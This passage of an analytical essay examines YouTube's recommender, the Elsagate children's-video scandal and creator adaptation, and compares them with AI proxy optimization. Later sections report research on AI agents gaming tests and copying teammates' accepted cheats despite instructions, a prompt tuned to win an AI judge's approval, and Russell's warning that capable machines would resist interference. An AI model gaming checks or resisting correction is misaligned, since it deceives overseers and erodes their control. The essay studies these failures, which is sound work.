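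Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, added that comparison. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, 93 of them from people who watched mostly far-right news. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube knew the same things about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed simple rules. One always played the top suggestion in the sidebar, one played a random suggestion from the sidebar, and one played a random suggestion from the homepage. The researchers scored every video by the political leaning of its channel and calculated

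gap = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive gap means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The gap was positive on average for all three rules. In the researchers' regression, it was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top suggestion and 0.016 for the random sidebar pick, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. It was small for centrists and grew with the person's taste for far-right videos.

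Hosseinmardi and colleagues also found that people who watched several far-right videos close together went on to watch more, but bots with the same history did not get correspondingly more partisan suggestions. The burst therefore seems to reflect a change in the person's interests. In another experiment, bots followed a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

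The researchers conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderates them. This is good evidence about adults on desktop computers after 2019, when YouTube had already changed its treatment of borderline videos. But the recommender had presumably already influenced the real person's history, since it would include suggestions the person had accepted. The bots and the person also drew on the same stock of videos. If creators had learned from years of viewing figures to make angrier videos, both the bots and the person would have encountered them, and subtracting one result from the other would have cancelled out that effect.

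*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment on an Indian app similar to TikTok, with about 200 million users, under the pseudonym TipTop. The platform let Kalra, an economist, replace the personalised feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with randomly picked posts, while 6 million others kept their usual feeds. Kalra counted "toxic" posts, meaning abusive political posts aimed at India's Muslim minority.

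Over a month, people with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the app. Users who had previously seen the largest number of toxic posts saw 49% fewer than the 38 that similar users saw with the ordinary feed. But users who had previously seen the fewest saw 13 instead of 10, so personalisation had been keeping such posts away from them. Users with the random feed were also 18% more likely to share a toxic post once they had seen one, which Kalra takes as evidence that people seek out what they already like.

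Kalra notes that creators' incentives did not change, because only 1% of users got the random feed. The 27% therefore reflects how the algorithm selects among existing posts. If TipTop gave everyone a random feed, creators could no longer win viewers by making posts angrier or better, and the supply of posts would presumably change in ways this experiment could not detect.

A recommender can change what it shows people even when creators don't change what they make. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to sleep. Viewers who got the promotion used the platform 14.75% more late at night, and the effect lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender learning from the clips that these viewers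 liked celebrity videos, then showing them more. A platform that tests a change for a week can therefore miss both what the recommender learns from it and how creators respond.

Counting clicks is easier than running any of these experiments, but it measures neither loss. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who goes to Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. The click counts as caused by the recommender, although the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Estimates of how much YouTube viewing comes from recommendations have the same weakness, and they disagree. Haroon and colleagues cite over 70% of what people watch, while Yesilada and Lewandowsky cite 30% of views. Toy Monster's views from suggested videos are also an unreliable measure of the recommender's effect, because some of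 those children would have found Spider-Man and Elsa without help.

### Did the audience come first?

Some political scientists think research has focused too much on the recommender. Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, followed 35 right-wing channels, from mainstream conservatives to open white nationalists. Views of the more extreme channels rose until mid-2017 and then fell steeply, about a year and a half before YouTube began demoting such material in January 2019. The extreme creators nevertheless uploaded more in 2017 and 2018. Mainstream conservatives also uploaded more, and their audiences grew or held steady.

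Munger and Phillips explain this by supply and demand. Video had become cheap to make, and YouTube was good at matching it with people who wanted it. An audience for extreme views already existed, but television had offered it little. When conservative channels closer to most viewers' opinions appeared, many viewers switched to them. Munger and Phillips reasonably present this as a hypothesis that fits the trends. The decline began before the 2019 change, so that change did not start it, but YouTube adjusts its recommender constantly, and an unannounced change in 2017 could have contributed.

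Their upload figures suggest that creators don't always follow audience numbers, since they made more videos as the audience shrank. Some may have been ideologues who would post regardless. In a research proposal for the American Social Science Research Council's *Social Data Research Fellowship*, Munger argued that if ideologues supply most extreme videos, YouTube has to demote or ban them, but if profit-seekers do, YouTube can remove the incentive by taking advertising off the videos. By this reasoning, YouTube's 2017 rule on family characters was the right sort of remedy for most of the known Elsagate makers.

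Munger's later book, *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024), focuses on how creators adapt. YouTube shows creators counts of their views, likes and comments, and they change their videos in response. Munger thinks that what people call radicalisation is best understood as audiences and creators radicalising each other, and writes that YouTubers are "not 'Creators' but Creations". The book also reports that scholars had cited Bridle's essay on children's videos only 67 times, compared with 371 times for a 2018 newspaper column about YouTube's recommender leading viewers to extremes. Munger suspects that the column's theory caught on because it implied an easy remedy, which was for Google to change the algorithm and accept lower profits.

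This is a good corrective, though "demand" needs care with toddlers. Munger means the audience as YouTube measures it. That measure is at least related to what adults want to watch when they seek out a political channel, but for a one-year-old in front of an autoplaying tablet, it may reflect little more than time spent near a screen, and creators will still respond to it.

### Why audits and viewing records disagree

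Audits tend to find that YouTube suggests extreme videos, but studies of real viewing records tend to find that people reach those videos in other ways. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, built a small model in which both findings hold. It has 600 users, 600 items and five political topics. Extreme topics appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest, and the recommender suggests to each user what similar users have consumed.

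The researchers first let new users pick at random from 20 suggestions a round. The share of extreme topics in the suggestions grew whatever topic a user started with. For users who began with a far-right item, the far-right share grew from about 13% to 17% over 20 rounds. When users instead picked according to taste, they consumed, on average, no more extreme material than they would have chosen from the whole catalogue. Most people skipped the extreme items, and the recommender learned to offer fewer.

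Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof, because it shows that the two sets of findings can be compatible but not whether YouTube works this way. They add that the result depends on how few people like a topic, so it would apply equally to other niche topics, such as Japanese carpentry. The model also uses a catalogue that never changes, so it covers how the recommender selects among existing items but not how creators adapt.

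Stöcker and Preuss, who called unsuitable recommendations collateral damage, used a simulation to show how such recommendations could arise unintentionally. The simulated recommender has slightly wrong information about each of 10,000 videos and treats two videos as more alike whenever someone watches one after the other. A few mistaken suggestions therefore reinforce themselves if viewers let the next video play. With autoplay running half the time, the share of unsuitable suggestions rose steadily over ten rounds of training. It rose even when the simulated viewers never accepted an unsuitable video, because accepting any recommendation strengthened links between videos. Stöcker and Preuss acknowledge that the simulation is small and simplified and may make those links too strong. They suggest limiting how many videos autoplay can run in a row.

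Their account fits the foul-mouthed pony cartoon, which its makers meant for adults. It fits ToyFamily's copied thumbnails much less well, because YouTube didn't intend the mix-up but the uploader had apparently planned it. Once creators can profit from a recommender's mistakes, they will produce videos that cause more of them, so a simulation without creators will understate the problem.

### What carries over to small children

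Most of this research concerns adults and politics. Its main finding, that people's own tastes matter more than the recommender, applies least to young children. Adults who want extreme videos can search, subscribe or follow a link from another site. A two-year-old can do little of this, and a parent often chooses only the first video. The videos after that depend far more on the recommender.

Some of the artificial viewers resemble toddlers more than the real adults do. Hosseinmardi's bot that always plays the top sidebar suggestion behaves much like a child with autoplay on, and so do Haroon's simulated viewers. The caveat that real people do not follow every suggestion matters much less for a child who cannot work the controls. In the model of the amplification paradox, toddlers probably fall between the users who pick at random and those who pick by taste.

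Taste may not protect toddlers. Adults in the model avoid extreme items because they recognise and don't want them. A fake Peppa Pig video attracts a toddler for the same reason a real one does, and the girl in the BBC's report could not tell them apart. Elsa was also too popular a subject for a recommender to learn to drop.

Adults can also correct the recommender. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024), simulated users filled their homepages with one political topic and then tried to get rid of it. Clicking "Not interested" on the recommended videos removed 88% of them on average. In a survey of 300 American adults, 44% did not know the button existed, so many parents could probably make better use of it. But none of the methods tested changed the suggestions beside a playing video much, and autoplay picks the next video from those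 suggestions.

Kalra's finding about people who had seen few toxic posts may carry over to YouTube in a limited way. If a child's account has been used only for nursery rhymes, its history helps the recommender keep other material out, and a random feed drawn from all of YouTube would be worse. The history may help less on a shared account, where it is partly the parent's.

Researchers could repeat the bot experiment for children, using longer viewing histories than the ten videos per child that Woods and colleagues requested. One bot would watch what the child watched next, and a second would let autoplay run. Coders who did not know which bot had watched which videos would then judge their suitability. This would show whether autoplay leads toddlers to less suitable videos than the ones they or their parents choose, though only for the videos creators were making at the time.

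### Dividing the harm of Elsagate

For the costume skits and fake cartoons, Elsagate resembles the version of the example in which A's maker stays. Good children's videos, including *Sesame Street*, remained on YouTube throughout 2017. When YouTube later let parents approve every channel in its children's app, families that used the setting could avoid fake cartoons entirely, no matter how many creators had made. If we let creators adapt first, the bad videos would have done children almost no harm under a recommender that picked by value, so nearly all of the harm is selection loss.

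If we first count the harm the recommender would do with a fixed supply of videos, and then add the effect of creators adapting to it, we attribute most of the harm to creators. YouTube began to favour watch time in 2012, but the superhero format took off only in 2014 and 2015. For about two years, YouTube used a similar measure of engagement but had few such videos to recommend. That period is a rough approximation of the fixed-supply case, but the comparison is far from clean because YouTube's audience of small children was growing and the separate children's app did not yet exist.

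The recommender and the creators each caused most of the harm, in the sense that better recommendations would have prevented most of it and so would the absence of copycat videos. For YouTube in 2017, the more useful question was which side it could change faster, and that was the creators. YouTube could remove advertising from a whole category of videos by announcing a new policy, but nobody had a measure of a video's value to a toddler that the recommender could use instead of watch time.

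Parodies for adults and the Toy Freaks videos do not fit this pattern. The parodies count as selection loss in either order, and neither loss includes the harm to the girls filmed for Toy Freaks.

Later changes look more like the version in which A's maker quits. Children's channels released less original work after their income fell in 2020, and cheap AI videos may now be taking views from careful makers. If these makers quit, even a perfect recommender can't show children the videos they would have made. Nobody has measured how many have quit.

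### What data would settle it

YouTube could fill in all four cells of the table with a single experiment. In some randomly chosen languages, it would rank "made for kids" videos partly by the ratings of parents or early-years teachers. Creators' share of advertising income would stay the same. A small group of viewers in each of these languages would keep the old ranking. Coders would judge samples of what both groups watched, once in the first week and again after a year.

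In the example's numbers, if A's maker is still there and D's maker gives up during the year, the results would be:

| Viewers | First week | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| New ranking, by value | 8 (A) | 8 (A) |
| Old ranking, by engagement | 1 (D) | 5 (B) |

The 7-point difference in the first week is selection loss from the adapted supply, since creators have not had time to react. Viewers with the old ranking then gain 4 points. Their recommender has not changed, so the whole gain comes from what creators have stopped making. Languages where YouTube changed nothing would show how much of any change would have happened anyway.

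Skits without dialogue can attract viewers who speak different languages, so creators could keep making them for viewers elsewhere. A studio that publishes in several languages would respond to the average of its markets. Ratings might also be easy to game. The experiment would have to last long enough for creators to notice. In the German study of small channels, the researchers tracked uploads for six months.

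Data from past changes are harder to interpret. Munger counted 87,000 political videos in 2016, about twice as many as in 2014, and more than 200,000 in 2020, nearly 50,000 more than in 2019. The 2020 rise came just after YouTube began demoting borderline videos, but it doesn't show that creators ignored the change, because the pandemic began in the same period and the totals mix creators YouTube demoted with those it didn't. For children's videos, the June 2019 limits on recommendations came only seven months before the "made for kids" rules, so their effects are hard to separate, and outsiders don't know which channels the limits affected.

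YouTube may already hold better evidence about Elsagate itself. Some of the experiments it ran on its recommender between 2015 and 2017 must have given a few costume skits extra views more or less by chance. If other channels copied those skits more often than similar skits that got no extra views, the difference would measure how strongly creators were following the recommender. YouTube would need only its old logs and the upload dates of the copies.

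## What does the case show about AI systems that optimize a proxy?

With children's videos, people did much of the optimizing. Creators worked out what the recommender rewarded, and it recommended their videos to viewers. Some writers on the risks of advanced AI nevertheless cite recommenders as an early, mild example of a machine pursuing the wrong goal, and argue that more capable machines would do far more damage.

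### The argument from recommenders

The best-known version of this argument is in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He notes that AI researchers build machines to achieve whatever objective people give them, but people can seldom state what they want completely and correctly, so the machine gets a flawed objective. Social media companies, for example, typically had their algorithms maximize clicks. Russell argues that an algorithm gets more clicks by changing people's preferences until they are easier to predict than by showing them things they already like. He says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm pushes users towards extremes. Russell blames these "fairly unintelligent algorithms", with some human help, for a resurgence of fascism among other things, and expects much worse from a really intelligent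 one.

Russell's later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, makes a more cautious claim about the present, that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization. In it, Russell also warns that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would gather resources and defend itself against anyone who tried to interfere.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an influential essay by an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on recommenders. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for goals that are hard to measure, such as helping Bob decide whether he should. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies. People build proxies for the things they care about, but the proxies eventually stop tracking those things.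 The police, for example, might raise the public's reported sense of security by hiding their own failures.

Christiano expects people to notice such problems and repair the proxies "for a while". Later, he thinks, the repairs will become too complicated for human reasoning and will have to be found by trial and error, again aimed at something measurable. By then, millions of systems pursuing simple goals will be working against any large-scale fix.

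### Which premises the children's videos support

The case strongly supports the premise that proxies diverge from goals. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes recommenders as working as designed while optimizing signals that differ from what people value. A tablet that plays nonsense to a one-year-old for an hour is a clear example.

Some evidence also supports Christiano's claim that machine learning widens the gap between how well we can pursue easily measured goals and hard-to-measure ones. It comes more from the AI-generated videos than from Elsagate, in which people in costumes searched for what drew views. Generative AI made it much easier to test cartoons against viewing figures, but not to find out whether they were good for children.

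The case gives little support to Russell's claim that recommenders change users' preferences to make them more predictable. Small children already liked Elsa and Spider-Man, and nobody has shown that YouTube altered their tastes. Any gain from altering them would probably be small compared with the gain from showing children what they would already watch. A Berkeley-led team that included Russell found that certain recommenders try to manipulate users' preferences, according to CITRIS, a University of California research institute. This suggests that such manipulation is possible, but does not show that it happened to toddlers.

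Creators thought of the poisoned gumball and the copied thumbnails, so describing Elsagate as harm done by an algorithm attributes their ideas to the algorithm. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, points out that people often blame either algorithms or human behaviour for problems that both caused. Elsagate is therefore better evidence about how software and people jointly optimized a proxy than about what software would do by itself.

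### An analogy from language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem on a smaller scale. They often train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its score as a proxy for quality. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The language model does not change, so this resembles a recommender choosing from a fixed set of videos. In reinforcement learning, developers train the language model to write higher-scoring answers, much as creators change their videos to suit a recommender.

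Comparing creators to an AI system is only an analogy, because reinforcement learning adjusts one model in small steps, while creators are many separate people who know what they are being paid for and can quit.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers push either method too far. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large reward model played the part of the human judges. The researchers called its verdict the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell as optimization continued. The results fitted these formulas:

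best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-*n*, *d*² is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when the reward model picks from about 150 answers and falls to about 0.66 when it picks from 60,000.

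Selection also reaches its practical limit sooner, because doubling *d* from 2 to 4 would mean raising *n* from about 150 to about 24 million answers per question. In reinforcement learning, *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so doubling it took about twice as much training. Each step starts from the model the previous one produced, much as creators start from last month's successful videos.

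However, adaptation through reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-*n*. Creators can likewise respond to a proxy by making better videos than any that existed before, as MrBeast believes his team does.

Gao and colleagues also calculated that developers could get a higher gold score by periodically training a new reward model on fresh judgments. YouTube does something comparable when it changes its measures. But the researchers did not expect their results to cover deliberate manipulation of the proxy, because their models were too weak for it. YouTube's creators were capable of it, so the formulas may understate the problem there.

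### What researchers found in 2025 and 2026

Recent work shows that selecting outputs by an imperfect proxy can do harm by itself. Khalaf and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), derived conditions under which such selection must eventually lower true quality. They also found that hedging, which limits how strongly the proxy drives the choice, worked better than always taking the top score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that turn images and instructions into actions. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured those whose scores overstated their quality, and choosing less strictly among the high scorers helped only modestly.

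Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization a given amount of human feedback can support. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is how far developers let the answers move (Gao's *d*²), the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

Moving the answers further than log *M* therefore brings no more real improvement and risks making them worse. Taken at face value, the formula implies that increasing feedback from 600 comparisons to 300,000, as the researchers did, raises the possible gain by only about 40%. The formula also suggests, very loosely, that a platform should optimize gently for viewers who provide little feedback, such as toddlers, who provide almost none.

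Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern with best-of-*n* and with an idealized form of reinforcement learning. But the idealized version only gave new weights to answers the original model had already written. Both methods worked on a fixed supply of answers, so the study does not show what happens when the supply adapts, as it did on YouTube.

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers it in training that changes the model. Larger models and better rewards both reduced reward hacking, but the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9% under an improved reward.

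Developers can also adapt a system by rewriting its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised the share of explanations an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt included terms the judge tended to approve, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Creators who packed their titles with popular keywords did much the same thing.

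Wahi separates adapting to a fixed judge from cases in which the judge changes in response. Gao's main experiments are in the first group, while YouTube and its creators belong in the second because each kept reacting to the other. Wahi also warns against treating *d* as a measure of danger, because a small change can be enough to reach an exploit that lies close to the starting point. Copying a thumbnail style was a small change for the makers of ToyFamily.

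### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Creators also learn from one another, and so can AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit the tests and to report any task they could not complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

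In other experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' code, marked to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents who cheated wrote their own code, so they were copying the idea rather than the text.

A view count works somewhat like the "accepted" label, since it shows other creators what the system rewards. Davey Orgill started a superhero channel after seeing such counts. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a method. Permission matters, because adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The method also matters, because when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

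If creators behave similarly, demonetizing a disturbing video but leaving it online is a weak deterrent, because other creators can still see the method and the views and may not know that it earns nothing. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the copying.

Vaid's agents differ from YouTube creators in ways that limit the comparison. The agents could not pass the faulty test honestly, whereas creators could succeed with wholesome videos. The agents also had no income to gain or lose, and nobody replaced the honest ones. On YouTube, a creator who earns too little may quit, while one with a hit can hire staff and open more channels.

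The agents' habit was also less durable than that of creators, who remember what worked. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

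Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the models responded very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Some human creators, including some on BreadTube, have also resisted.

### Objections and replies

YouTube could see the Elsagate failure and patch it, and the recommender did nothing to resist. This is one objection to drawing lessons from the case, but Christiano expects patches to work for a while, so a successful patch can't show whether he is right about what happens later.

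High viewing figures would have looked like success, but parents and reporters raised the alarm more than a year before YouTube's large purge. They could recognize the problem because anyone can see that a cartoon of a sadistic dentist is wrong for a three-year-old. People might not spot a flaw as easily in work that only experts or other AI systems can check.

Another objection is that the harm was limited, because although some children were frightened, most of the videos were harmless and a parent could switch off the tablet. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) agree that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can usually fix the objective. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent pursuing a fixed objective based on outcomes causes a catastrophe, which they define as doing much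 worse than an agent that knows nothing. Random behaviour is safe in their model because causing great damage takes skill. To make the objective safe, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

On this account, the harm stayed limited because the recommender and the skit makers were weak optimizers. This reply is coherent, but it means Elsagate is not evidence for catastrophe. The theorem also does not describe YouTube, because YouTube kept changing its objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) similarly finds catastrophic proxies in simple models, but acknowledges that it shows only that they exist, not that they are likely.

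The hardest objection to answer with this case is that a recommender has no plans. The system YouTube described in 2016 predicted watch time, but it did not plan how to increase watch time the next year or how to stop engineers from changing it. Russell's machine that defends its objective would need different kinds of abilities, and nothing in the children's case shows them emerging.

Christiano would reply that the planning need not happen inside one program. In the essay, he also worries about reasoning spread across "a whole economy of interacting agents". Creators did plan, building suspense, copying rivals and misspelling characters' names to get past filters. But they were people, so YouTube could stop paying them and reporters could call them. Software has since taken over some of that planning and now often chooses the themes of AI-generated children's videos, although a person still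 opens the account and collects the money.
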